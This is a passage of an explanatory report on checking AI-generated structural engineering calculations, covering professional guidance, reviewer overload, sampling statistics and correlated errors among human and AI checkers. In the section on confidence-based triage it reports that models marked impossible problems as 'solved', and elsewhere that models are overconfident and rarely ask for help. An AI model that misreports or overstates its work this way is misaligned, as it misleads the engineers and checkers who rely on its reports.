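External auditors had found no breach of the company's procedures. The researchers had a similar result at an international energy company that also had a clean audit record. Both companies had asked for the research because their projects had problems, so they may not be typical. Still, the findings show that initials in a "Checked by" box are weak evidence that anyone checked the work, even in a company that passes its audits.

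### Professional guidance on language models

The Institution of Structural Engineers advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior engineer who will get some answers wrong. It adds that models are overconfident and, unlike a good junior, unlikely to ask for help.

The Institution recommends telling the model the country, type of structure and materials, then asking for one step at a time, such as the formula for a beam's moment resistance. The answer should include clause and equation numbers and define every symbol. A person should then do the calculation. The Institution also advises engineers to confirm that the equations exist in the design code, and to use simplified checks to confirm the results of any structural analysis.

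The advice to leave the calculation to a person is based on the Institution's outdated view that models cannot calculate reliably. The Institution supports this view with an answer that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, gave in June 2025 when asked how reliable such models are. A model's answer about its own reliability is poor evidence. The best models in Yang and Wang's 2026 tests solved every standard mechanics problem without a calculator. Those tests did not cover design codes, so the advice to look up every clause is still sound.

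The Institution compares checking a model's work to checking a graduate's. The checking engineer should know the type of calculation well and confirm that the author followed the process correctly. Whoever used the model to produce the work remains responsible for it. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) observe in the legal news service Law360 that AI already does substantive work on construction projects, often without anyone asking how this affects liability.

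The comparison with a graduate is useful because it discourages reviewers from trusting a result just because it came from a computer. But a reviewer learns what a particular graduate tends to get wrong, and this is harder with a model whose results can change from day to day, as Opus 5's did in Yang and Wang's tests. AI systems also make a different mix of errors from graduates, and a reviewer who only confirms the process could miss the wrong inputs typical of AI systems that use analysis software.

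The Institution strongly discourages using a language model as an independent checker, because models lack the experience, judgement and understanding of context to recognise subtle but serious errors. Designers may use one to look for omissions and inconsistencies in their own reasoning, although language models did poorly at finding omissions in Fox and colleagues' tests. Once designers issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer has to check it and accept responsibility.

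Stricter rules apply to highway structures in Categories 2 and 3, which need a separate check team. The designers must record which language model they used in the documents they give the checker. The checker should not use the same model or any tool based on it, because it could miss the same errors. An office can easily break this rule by accident because many company tools are "wrappers", in-house software built around a commercial model from a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft Copilot can also run on OpenAI's models, so a designer who uses Copilot and a checker who uses ChatGPT may be using the same model.

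The Institution states the rule only for Categories 2 and 3. For an ordinary 15 m bridge in Category 1, it requires a human checker but does not say whether the checker may consult the designer's model.

### When output grows faster than review capacity

The closest field evidence on how a limited number of reviewers handle AI output comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before the author merges it into the main code.

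| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. On the same scale, the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose only from 39 to about 65. Each reviewer was therefore commenting on roughly as many changes as before, and approvals without comment and automated reviews accounted for most of the growth. The median change also grew from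 35 to 61 lines.

People still reviewed some AI-written code closely. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. These comparisons are correlational, and the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that He and colleagues could not measure.

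He et al. describe the merge rate, the share of changes that pass review, as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. Even a flat rate would be weak evidence that quality had held up, because the rate can stay high if the changes are good or if the reviewers are lenient. An engineering office would have the same problem if it measured quality by the share of calculations its checkers approve.

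The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative because it depends on what happens after merging. It fell slightly, but a revert requires someone to notice the error and decide to undo the whole change. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong, reviewers catch 35, and colleagues later revert 10 of the remaining 15. The revert rate is then 1%. Now suppose reviewers become less thorough and catch only 20 of the 50, so 30 get through. If colleagues notice and revert only a third of these, perhaps because fewer people have read the code, the revert rate is still 1%, even though twice as many errors got through review.

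Developers can also fix an error with a new change, without reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. It is mildly reassuring that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code within two weeks of merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. They also did not measure how many errors the automated reviews caught.

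This was one company with unlimited access to AI tools and a public target, so output might grow less at another organisation, with less strain on its reviewers. But the signals that appear after the fact would be even weaker for engineering calculations, because a design error can stay hidden for decades.

An office that works under CG 300 can't replace the human checker with an automated one, because every category requires another engineer. If the workload doubled, the most likely result would be more approvals without comment. The company's software recorded every comment, so He and colleagues could detect such approvals. An engineering office could get similar data by having checkers record the minutes spent and errors found next to their initials.

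## Sampling theory: what checking only some of the results can show

An office that cannot check every calculation can check a random sample, either to estimate how many results are wrong or to remove some of the errors. Checking a sample large enough for the estimate may remove only a small share of the errors.

If reviewers check a random fraction f of the results and correct every error they find, the residual error rate is

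q(1 − fd).

With a base error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 70% and a check on one result in five, the residual error rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.70) = 4.3%. In a batch of 1,000 results, 50 are wrong, about 10 of those are in the sample, and the reviewer finds 7. The 4.3% is an average across the whole batch, with a rate of 1.5% among the 200 checked results and 5% among the 800 unchecked ones.

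The same 200 checks are more useful for estimating the error rate. If the reviewer finds 7 errors, or 3.5% of the sample, dividing by the 70% detection rate gives an estimated error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 10%. This precision depends mostly on the number of results checked, not on their share of the batch. Checking 200 of 10,000 results would give about as good an estimate, but the reviewer would remove only 7 of 500 errors. Estimating a 5% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checks, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

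### How many clean results are enough

Sometimes the office only wants to show that the error rate is below some limit p. If the true rate were p, the chance that n randomly chosen results are all correct would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 299 clean results after rounding up. But a sample can also appear clean because the checker missed errors. If the checker catches a share d of errors, the chance of finding an error in any one result is pd, which replaces p in the formula. With d = 70%, the office needs 427 clean results, which would take about 250 hours at the wind-load survey's 35 minutes per check.

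| Error rate to rule out | Perfect checker | d = 70% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 7,488 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did the same calculation for records of AI systems at work. They assumed that human graders find 80% of flaws and AI scanners find half. To rule out a 5% rate of flawed records, they therefore required about 75 records in which graders found no flaws, or about 120 in which scanners found none. *Counting the Bandages* applies the formula to the decision to stop checking altogether. In its example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%, and a worker needs 352 clean drafts to show that the rate is that low.

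The table's last column matters because of the low-prevalence effect. A more accurate AI system may lower its checkers' detection rate, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can therefore cost more to verify. An office that wants to show an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1% needs ten times as many clean results from the same checker. If the checker's detection rate also falls from 70% to 40%, the office needs nearly 18 times as many.

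Even a good system will often fail to produce a clean sample. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance that 299 results are all correct is only 22%. After one error, the office can continue, but it needs 473 results in total, with no second error, to support the same claim. The formula assumes a large batch and independent errors. Errors with a shared cause can raise the required number considerably, while a small batch lowers it. For a building with 400 calculations, 180 clean ones, almost half the batch, are enough to rule out an error rate above 1%.

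### Estimates from a checker who makes mistakes

So far the checker has missed errors but never flagged a correct result. With false alarms, the share of results that the checker flags, or apparent error rate, is

qd + (1 − q)a.

With q = 5%, d = 70% and a = 2%, the apparent rate is 3.5% + 1.9% = 5.4%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of mistake happen to almost cancel out. In 1,000 results, the checker misses 15 errors and flags 19 correct results. About 35% of the flags are false.

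This agreement is a coincidence, and it fails when the error rate changes. If q drops to 1%, the same checker flags 2.7% of results, so an office that tracked only the flag rate would see it halve when the true error rate had fallen by four-fifths. If every result is correct, the checker still flags 2%.

If the office knows d and a, it can work backwards:

q = (apparent rate − a) / (d − a).

In this example, (5.4% − 2%) / 68% returns the 5%. But an office rarely knows the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. If it assumes a detection rate of 70% and the true one is 50%, the apparent rate is 4.4% and the formula returns 3.5%. Investigating every flag removes the false alarms but doesn't find the missed errors, so the office still needs to estimate the detection rate, d, from calculations with seeded errors.

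### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide what to do with a delivery. An inspector checks n items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most c are defective. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes how such a plan can protect both the customer, who wants bad batches rejected, and the supplier, who wants good ones accepted. A plan's operating characteristic curve shows how well it does this by giving the probability of acceptance for every possible defect rate in the batch.

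Suppose an office checks 80 results from a large batch and accepts the batch if it counts no more than two errors. The table gives four points on the curve for three kinds of checker.

| True error rate | Perfect checker accepts | d = 70%, no false alarms | d = 70%, a = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 64% |
| 2% | 78% | 90% | 49% |
| 5% | 23% | 47% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 2% |

A checker who misses 30% of errors doubles the chance that a batch with a 5% error rate passes. False alarms make batches less likely to pass, and here they cause the plan to reject more than a third of the batches that are 99% correct. The plan looks strict on bad batches in the last column because the checker is counting correct results as errors.

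Quality engineers have studied inspection errors since the 1930s. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a Virginia Tech dissertation, derives the probability of accepting a batch when inspectors sometimes reject good items and accept defective ones. It also examines the extra cost of using a plan designed for a perfect inspector. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) extends the theory to several inspectors who examine the same items without seeing each other's verdicts.

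Maisano and colleagues give an example with five hypothetical inspectors of luxury clothing. In the middle scenario, each inspector flags between 6% and 30% of good garments and misses between 5.5% and 44.5% of defective ones. If a garment passes only when all five approve it, their formulas imply that the group misses almost no defects but rejects 66% of good garments. With a majority vote, the group misses about 7% of defects and rejects about 4% of good garments, which is better than almost any of the five alone. Maisano and colleagues assume that the inspectors err independently, but note that real inspectors may tend to misjudge the same flaw.

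In many schemes, inspectors check all of a rejected batch and correct the errors they find. The average outgoing quality is the error rate that remains after these corrections, averaged over accepted and rejected batches. With a perfect checker and batches of 1,000, this average never exceeds about 1.6% under the plan above. Slightly bad batches often pass with their errors, while very bad ones nearly always get a full check that removes every error.

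This ceiling disappears if the checker misses 30% of errors, because even a full check then leaves 30% of them in place. The outgoing error rate is 3.0% when the true error rate is 5%, and 6% when it is 20%.

The plan is also no more efficient than plain random checking if every batch has the same error rate. At 5%, it requires an average of 571 checks per 1,000 results and leaves an error rate of 3.0%, the same as a random check of 571 results. It is more efficient when batches differ. If half of them have an error rate of 1% and the other half 9%, the plan needs about 497 checks per batch and leaves 2.1%, compared with 3.3% for the same number of random checks, because nearly all the batches checked in full are those with the 9% rate. An office could therefore benefit from defining a batch as the calculations from one template or one model version, instead of a week's output, because error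 rates are likely to differ between templates and between versions.

### Sampling by consequence

A random sample is as likely to include the result for a purlin, a light beam that carries roofing, as the result for a column that carries six floors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results concern critical members, that an error in one of these does 20 times as much harm as an error in one of the others, and that 5% of the results in each group are wrong. The office has time for 200 checks.

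If the office picks the 200 at random, it removes 14% of the errors and 14% of the expected harm. If it checks all 100 critical results and 100 of the others, it removes the same number of errors, seven on average, but 51% of the expected harm. The residual error rate is 4.3% either way, so an office that reports only this rate would see no difference between the two plans.

To estimate the overall error rate from a weighted sample, the office has to estimate each group's rate separately and weight the two rates by the groups' sizes. Suppose errors occur in 10% of critical results and 4% of the rest. The second plan then finds about 10 errors in 200 checks, which gives an overall rate of 7% after dividing by d. The true rate is 4.6%, because critical results make up a much larger share of the sample than of the batch.

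Separate groups also help with rare kinds of work. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of the claims AI coding tools make about software, found that a uniform sample consisted mostly of simple factual claims, so it drew extra samples of the rarer types. These included explanations of mechanisms and diagnoses of faults, which were wrong about 10% of the time, more often than the simple claims. A uniform sample of an office's calculations would similarly consist mostly of ordinary beams and might include no connection with an unusual load path.

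The ranking should also reflect how likely each result is to be wrong, since a check on a critical result is wasted if the result is almost certainly right. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of finding likely errors in US food-benefit cases: a statistical risk score for each case, and an AI system that pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. Among the jurisdictions where both approaches could bring payment errors below a legal threshold, reviewing by risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining it with the AI flags.

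That advantage depends heavily on assumptions that nobody measured. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be real, and that checking a flag would take half as long as searching part of a case. The simulation's treatment of invisible errors is more useful to engineers. The AI could not flag income that an applicant had never reported, so in Massachusetts it ran out of detectable errors before reaching the threshold. An AI checking engineering calculations would likewise be unable to see a load that nobody mentioned in the brief.

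### Letting the AI system say which results to check

An AI system can also give a confidence level for each answer, so that people review only those with the lowest confidence. This triage works if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. If the reviewed fraction f contains a share g of all the errors, the residual rate is q(1 − gd). For a random sample, g equals f, so the benefit over random sampling depends on how far g exceeds f.

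In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much review such triage could save. Four language models were tested on six document tasks from financial services: extracting fund terms, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under a regulation, summarising filings and comparing filings. Each model did each task in three setups. In the first, it had to give only the answer. In the second, it also had to give a source passage and a stated confidence for each item. The third added a pass in which the model checked its own work. The resulting 72 configurations produced 5,093 scored items over three repeats.

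Fifty-seven of the 72 passed what Ahuja calls the demonstration bar, which requires one correct run. Only 32 also passed the production bar, which requires at least 99% accuracy, consistent answers across repeats, real citations and a useful confidence signal.

Ahuja calculated the review burden by using half the cases to choose a confidence threshold and then applying it to the other half. The threshold was meant to leave errors in no more than 1% of all items.

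| | Plain | With citations and confidence | With self-verification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Time per run | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |
| Share to review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Configurations within the 1% tolerance | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The counts in the last row are out of 20, although six tasks and four models would make 24 per setup. Halving the review saves a lot of work, but three of the 20 configurations with citations and confidence failed to hold the tolerance. Ahuja describes self-verification as the only setup that fails to hold the tolerance, but its result differs from the second setup's by one configuration.

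The 100% for the plain setup comes more from definition than from measurement, because without a confidence signal there is nothing to sort the items by. An office could still review a random sample. If 3.8% of items are wrong and reviewers catch every error they look at, reviewing a random 74% would bring the average error rate down to 1%. The plain tools also extracted every fund term correctly, so that task needed no review to stay within the tolerance, and an ordinary audit could have suggested this. For the second setup, random review would have to cover 81% of the items, so the fairer comparison is between 81% and 49%.

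No people took part, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer corrects every error in the reviewed part. In the second setup, 5.2% of items were wrong. If one percentage point of this lies in the unreviewed part, the other 4.2 points lie in the reviewed part. A reviewer who detects 70% of errors would miss about 1.3 of those 4.2 points, leaving a residual rate of about 2.3%, more than twice the tolerance.

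Stated confidence was only weakly related to correctness. Given one right and one wrong item, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For summaries, the figure was 52%. The study is a single-author preprint by Ahuja, and four of its six tasks use artificial documents that are cleaner than real ones. An error in one answer key made two correct models look wrong and a third look perfect because it had made the same mistake.

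Engineering calculations probably resemble the harder tasks in this set. Accuracy was close to 100% for extracting terms, but about 80% for reconciling balances, which takes arithmetic, and 89% for applying a regulation. The errors that most need a human checker may also come with high confidence. For example, a system that takes a wrong snow load from the brief has no basis for reporting low confidence. Models likewise marked impossible problems as "solved".

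An office that tries triage therefore has to test the signal on its own work. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a mathematical model of AI scoring that assumes the reliability of the AI's reports is known, but notes that in practice this reliability generally has to come from data that people have verified. The office also needs to keep sampling the results it no longer reviews.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives the example of an invented conference where AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of them. Because nobody has read the other 800, the AI may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers. Auditing 192 of the 800 would estimate how much the AI missed to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide for calculations, where the error rate itself may be 5%.

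### Filtering before the expert

A separate AI checker can do the sorting instead. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one for mathematical proofs, where AI systems produce many candidates, few are valid, and experts have little time. One part searches a proof for possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and serious. The system aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small share of valid ones, usually 5%.

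Compared with a vote among repeated AI judgements, the method reduced the number of invalid proofs left for experts by 46% on average, and by 57% after extra training. The effect on an expert's workload follows from a formula in the paper. If a share v of candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share r of invalid ones and a share w of valid ones, the expert reads

1 + (1 − v)(1 − r) / (v(1 − w))

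candidates for every valid one. Suppose 10% of candidates are valid and w is 5%. On one set of competition problems, r rose from 38.4% with voting to 70.4% with the new method, which would cut the reading from 6.8 candidates to 3.8.

In contrast, most engineering calculations are right. If 95% are valid, an expert would read 1.05 results for every valid one without the filter and 1.02 with it. The filter would also remove some correct results. The limit on rejections protects valid proofs but doesn't restrict how many invalid ones pass, which is safe only because an expert reads everything that passes.

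The same filter might be more useful if people checked the results it rejects instead. In a test where Nie and colleagues set the threshold using separate proofs, the system rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. At those rates, it would flag about 77 of 1,000 calculations containing 50 errors, and 39 of those flagged would be wrong. A reviewer who found 70% of these 39 errors would reduce the residual error rate to 2.3%, compared with 4.7% after checking 77 calculations at random. However, nobody has shown that these rates carry over from proofs to calculations, and the 11 errors that the filter passed would go out without a human check.

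The study also provides a small measurement of the errors that expert checking misses. In one of its test sets, mathematicians had marked every step of 42 proofs as correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and found that five of the proofs (12%) were invalid, which another expert confirmed.

### Routine members and single structures

Sampling is easiest to defend for routine, repetitive members whose failure would do limited damage. Suppose an AI system has designed 600 purlins from one template, and a fault in the template affects 30% of them. Each random check has a 21% chance of selecting a faulty calculation and finding the fault, so ten checks have about a 90% chance of finding it at least once. This assumes that a reviewer who overlooks the fault in one calculation may still notice it in the next. The office can then correct the template and rerun all 600 calculations. Checking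 every purlin in detail would take 350 hours at 35 minutes each, mostly spent rereading the same lines.

Sampling works well for finding widespread faults, but if only one of the 600 calculations is wrong, a sample of 60 has a 7% chance of catching it.

The main objection to sampling is that each structure must be safe on its own. A factory can replace a defective bolt, and a customer who buys thousands may care mostly about the average, but a building's owner gets no benefit from correct calculations for other buildings. Suppose a building depends on 300 results, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a serious error. With no checking, the chance of at least one serious error is 78%. If checkers detect 70% of the errors in the results they check, checking a random fifth of the results lowers that chance only to 73%, and checking all of them still leaves it at 36%.

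An audit of past work is also a poor substitute for checking the current building. It measures the system that produced the sampled results, on the kind of task sampled. Opus 5's results shifted within about a day, so a few hundred clean results from last spring may be weak evidence about this week's output. The total number of errors also depends on volume. An office that produces three times as many calculations at half the error rate has 50% more errors in total. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same calculation for a review agency that receives three times as many applications.

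CG 300 requires a check for every highway structure. Elsewhere, an office could combine the two approaches. Suppose 30 of the building's 300 results concern critical members and there is time for 60 checks. If the office picks the 60 at random, the chance that a serious error remains in a critical member is about 12%. If it checks all 30 critical results first, the chance falls to 4%. The other 30 checks, spread over 270 ordinary members, could reveal a faulty template but could not show that the error rate is low.

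## Correlated errors: when checks are not independent

Much of the arithmetic so far assumes that errors and misses are independent. In practice, errors often share a cause, so one wrong result can make others more likely, and an error that one checker misses can be harder for a second to find because checkers often share habits. This changes how many results an office has to check and how much a second check is worth.

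### Two checks that fail separately

The most favorable results for double-checking come from a computer simulation that Stewart and Melchers published in 1989. They simulated the design of a rafter, the sloping roof member of a steel portal frame, with human errors and typical checks included. Checks that found 60% to 90% of errors improved reliability the most. Two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate structural failures caused by human error.

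If two checks each find a share d of the errors and fail independently, the share that both miss is (1 − d)². This is 16% when each check finds 60% of the errors and 1% when each finds 90%. If 50 of 1,000 results are wrong and d = 70%, 4.5 errors remain on average, a residual error rate of 0.45%.

Stewart's later simulation of a concrete beam uses the same method and explicitly assumes that each event is statistically independent of all others. Two engineers who learned from the same textbooks and read the same calculation sheet are less independent than this.

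Nessim and Jordaan (1985), in *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, had already proposed a weaker assumption, exchangeability. They model checking as a series of trials that each succeed or fail, with an uncertain success rate. The order of the trials doesn't matter, but each outcome is evidence about the others, because a miss suggests that the success rate may be low.

Suppose a review team finds 90% of errors in a quiet week and 50% in a rushed one, and both kinds of week are equally common. A single check still finds 70% on average. Two checks in the same week miss 1% of errors if the week is quiet and 25% if it is rushed, or 13% on average, which leaves 6.5 of the 50 errors instead of 4.5. In general, the share that two checks miss is

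(1 − d)² + v,

where v is the variance of the miss rate, here 0.2² = 0.04. Anything that makes errors harder for both checkers at the same time adds to v. In Nessim and Jordaan (1989), *The choice of optimal checking strategies for error control in structural engineering*, the same researchers use models of the errors left after checking to decide how much effort to spend on error control.

### Errors with a common cause

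Suppose a project has ten roof members and an AI system uses a snow load of 0.60 kN/m² for all of them when the site requires 0.90. This one mistake can make any number of the ten calculations wrong. Now suppose the base error rate, q, is 5% across 1,000 results from 100 ten-member projects. If errors are independent, about 40 projects contain at least one. If every error comes from a wrong load that affects a whole project, only five projects contain errors, but all ten results in each are wrong.

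The correlation r between two results from the same project measures this clustering. If one result is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong stays at 5% when r = 0 and rises to 24% when r = 0.2 (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95). When r = 1, all the results in a project are right or wrong together.

Clustering makes a sample less informative. The number of errors in m independent results has a variance of mq(1 − q). Correlation adds rq(1 − q) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results, so the total becomes

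mq(1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. With ten results per project and r = 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. An office that checks whole projects therefore needs 2.8 times as many results for the same precision.

In the previous section, a checker who found 70% of errors needed 427 clean results to rule out an error rate of 1%. If the check's findings on results from the same project have a correlation of r = 0.2, and the office checks all ten results from each project, the sample grows to about 1,200 results from 120 projects. At 35 minutes each, the checks would take about 700 hours instead of 250. Checking two results from each project gives a design effect of 1.2 and a sample of about 510. If the office checks only one result from each project (m = 1), 427 results are still enough.

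The figure of about 1,200 is cautious because it is enough for any pattern of errors with the same correlation. The design effect applies exactly to the precision of an estimated error rate, but the chance of a completely clean sample also depends on how the errors cluster. For example, if about 3% of projects have an increased error rate and the rest have no errors, 970 clean results from 97 projects are enough.

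The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and no study seems to have measured r for AI-generated calculations. Differences between designers alone would produce some clustering of errors. For the concrete beam, Stewart assumed that a designer at the 90th percentile of error rates makes nine times as many errors as one at the 10th, a spread he borrowed from estimates for operators of nuclear power plants. With an average error rate of 5% per result, this spread gives r of about 0.06 and a design effect of 1.5 for ten results by the same designer. A shared load, prompt or template could increase r well beyond that. An office that checks two results from each project can estimate r from its own records by counting how often both are wrong.

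### Finding the whole cluster

Clustering also has an advantage, because one discovery can lead to many corrections. In the earlier example of 100 projects, five of them spoiled by a wrong load, suppose a reviewer checks two of the ten results in each project and has a 70% chance of noticing the wrong load each time it appears.

| What happens after the check | Wrong results left (of 50) |
|---|---|
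| The reviewer corrects only the sheets in which they noticed the error | 43 |
| The reviewer traces the cause and corrects the project, but someone who overlooks the load once always overlooks it again | 15 |
| The reviewer traces the cause, and each sheet offers a new chance to notice it | 4.5 |

With 200 checks, the reviewer in the last row leaves as few errors as two independent checks of all 1,000 results would if errors were unrelated. Whether 43 errors remain or 4.5 depends on the reviewer asking where else the wrong value was used, which takes a minute. The office can answer only if it has a record of which calculations used which inputs, prompt and template. AI systems could make this easy, since software can log the inputs and rerun the affected calculations. If the snow load is typed separately into each request, somebody has to search for every calculation that used it.

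The 70% is too high for a wrong snow load, because a reader can't recognise the error from the sheet. If each check has a 40% chance of finding it, two checks find it in 64% of the affected projects at best. Opening the snow map once per project would probably be a better use of time than reading a second sheet.

### Errors that both checkers miss

The variance term v also describes errors that are hard for everybody. Suppose neither checker can detect 10 of the 50 errors, perhaps because they are in the brief and neither checker looks beyond it. Each checker finds 87.5% of the other 40, or 35 errors, so each still has an average detection rate of 70%. Tested separately, they would look the same as the two independent checkers.

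Together, the two checkers leave 10.6 errors, whereas two independent checkers would leave 4.5. The 10.6 consists of all 10 errors that neither can detect, plus 40 × 0.125² = 0.6 of the others. A third checker with the same blind spot would reduce the total only to 10.1, whereas three independent checkers would leave 1.4. Adding more checkers with this blind spot can't bring the residual error rate below 1%.

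The blind spot also distorts a popular method for estimating how many errors remain. Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Two reviewers can do the same with errors. If they find n₁ and n₂ errors separately, and b of these are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / b.

Two independent reviewers who each find 35 of 50 errors have about 24.5 in common, and the formula returns 35 × 35 / 24.5 = 50. With the blind spot, they have 30.6 in common, and the formula returns 40. Together they find 39.4 errors, so this larger overlap would lead the office to think that about one error remained, when the true number is between 10 and 11.

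An experiment with AI reviewers shows the same bias in real data. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had language models review 30 software-related documents that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the documents, found 56 errors when it reviewed them in a new session. GPT-5.4, from another company, found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 102. That estimate implies that 17 errors remained after both reviews, but the actual number was 65.

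These counts are approximate because Song's software matched comments to errors by location and wording, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The formula can also overestimate the total if one reviewer is good at arithmetic and the other at loads, because they will find few of the same errors. A small estimate of remaining errors is therefore poor evidence that the work is clean, though a large one is still a reason to keep checking.

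### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers have tested independence more thoroughly than structural engineers have. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Some advocates also argued that developers could test two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept every answer the versions agreed on, because two programs were unlikely to contain the same fault. An office that runs two AI systems and accepts matching results relies on the same argument.

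Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. In those, 23 of the 27 programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

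Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If failures were independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults resemble mistakes in structural calculations. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for only one of the two angles at which they do, 0° or 180°. This omits a case, as the roof beam calculation did with uplift. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. Both kinds of fault appeared despite a carefully revised specification. The most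 experienced real-time programmer's program contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

About half the faults in the N-version programming experiment involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the second explanation also applies to calculations, the next checker is likely to miss a larger share of the remaining errors after each round of checking. The experiment was controversial among proponents of N-version programming. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

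Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

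Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is enough for a long, flat triangle. This is a textbook shortcut like the ones Yang and Wang found in mechanics, and it appeared in programs written in different languages and by models from different companies.

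Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed tests from 387 for individual programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group only 419, so voting removed the failures peculiar to one program. But any group in which two programs contained the common mistake still failed about as often as either of them alone.

In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, the share dropped below 30%. Using a different model mattered much more than using a different programming language or changing the prompt. Voting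 in groups of five increased average reliability from 88% to 91%.

### How often language models make the same mistake

If two models calculate the same beam and disagree, someone will investigate, but if both give the same wrong answer, the error may go unnoticed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured part of this risk with multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

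Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 calculations wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20, comparing their answers misses 12 of the first model's 50 errors, a detection rate of 76%. The comparison also flags 30 results that the first model got right. The 20 is invented, and the 60% may not apply to calculations. Two models can easily choose the same wrong option out of three by chance, but they will rarely arrive at the same wrong bending moment unless they made the same mistake or started from the same wrong input. If both started from the same wrong snow load, the agreement rate would be much higher, because two otherwise correct calculations would match exactly.

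More accurate models have more errors in common, so a more accurate second model can be less independent of the first than one would expect from its accuracy. It may still be the better choice because it makes fewer errors in total.

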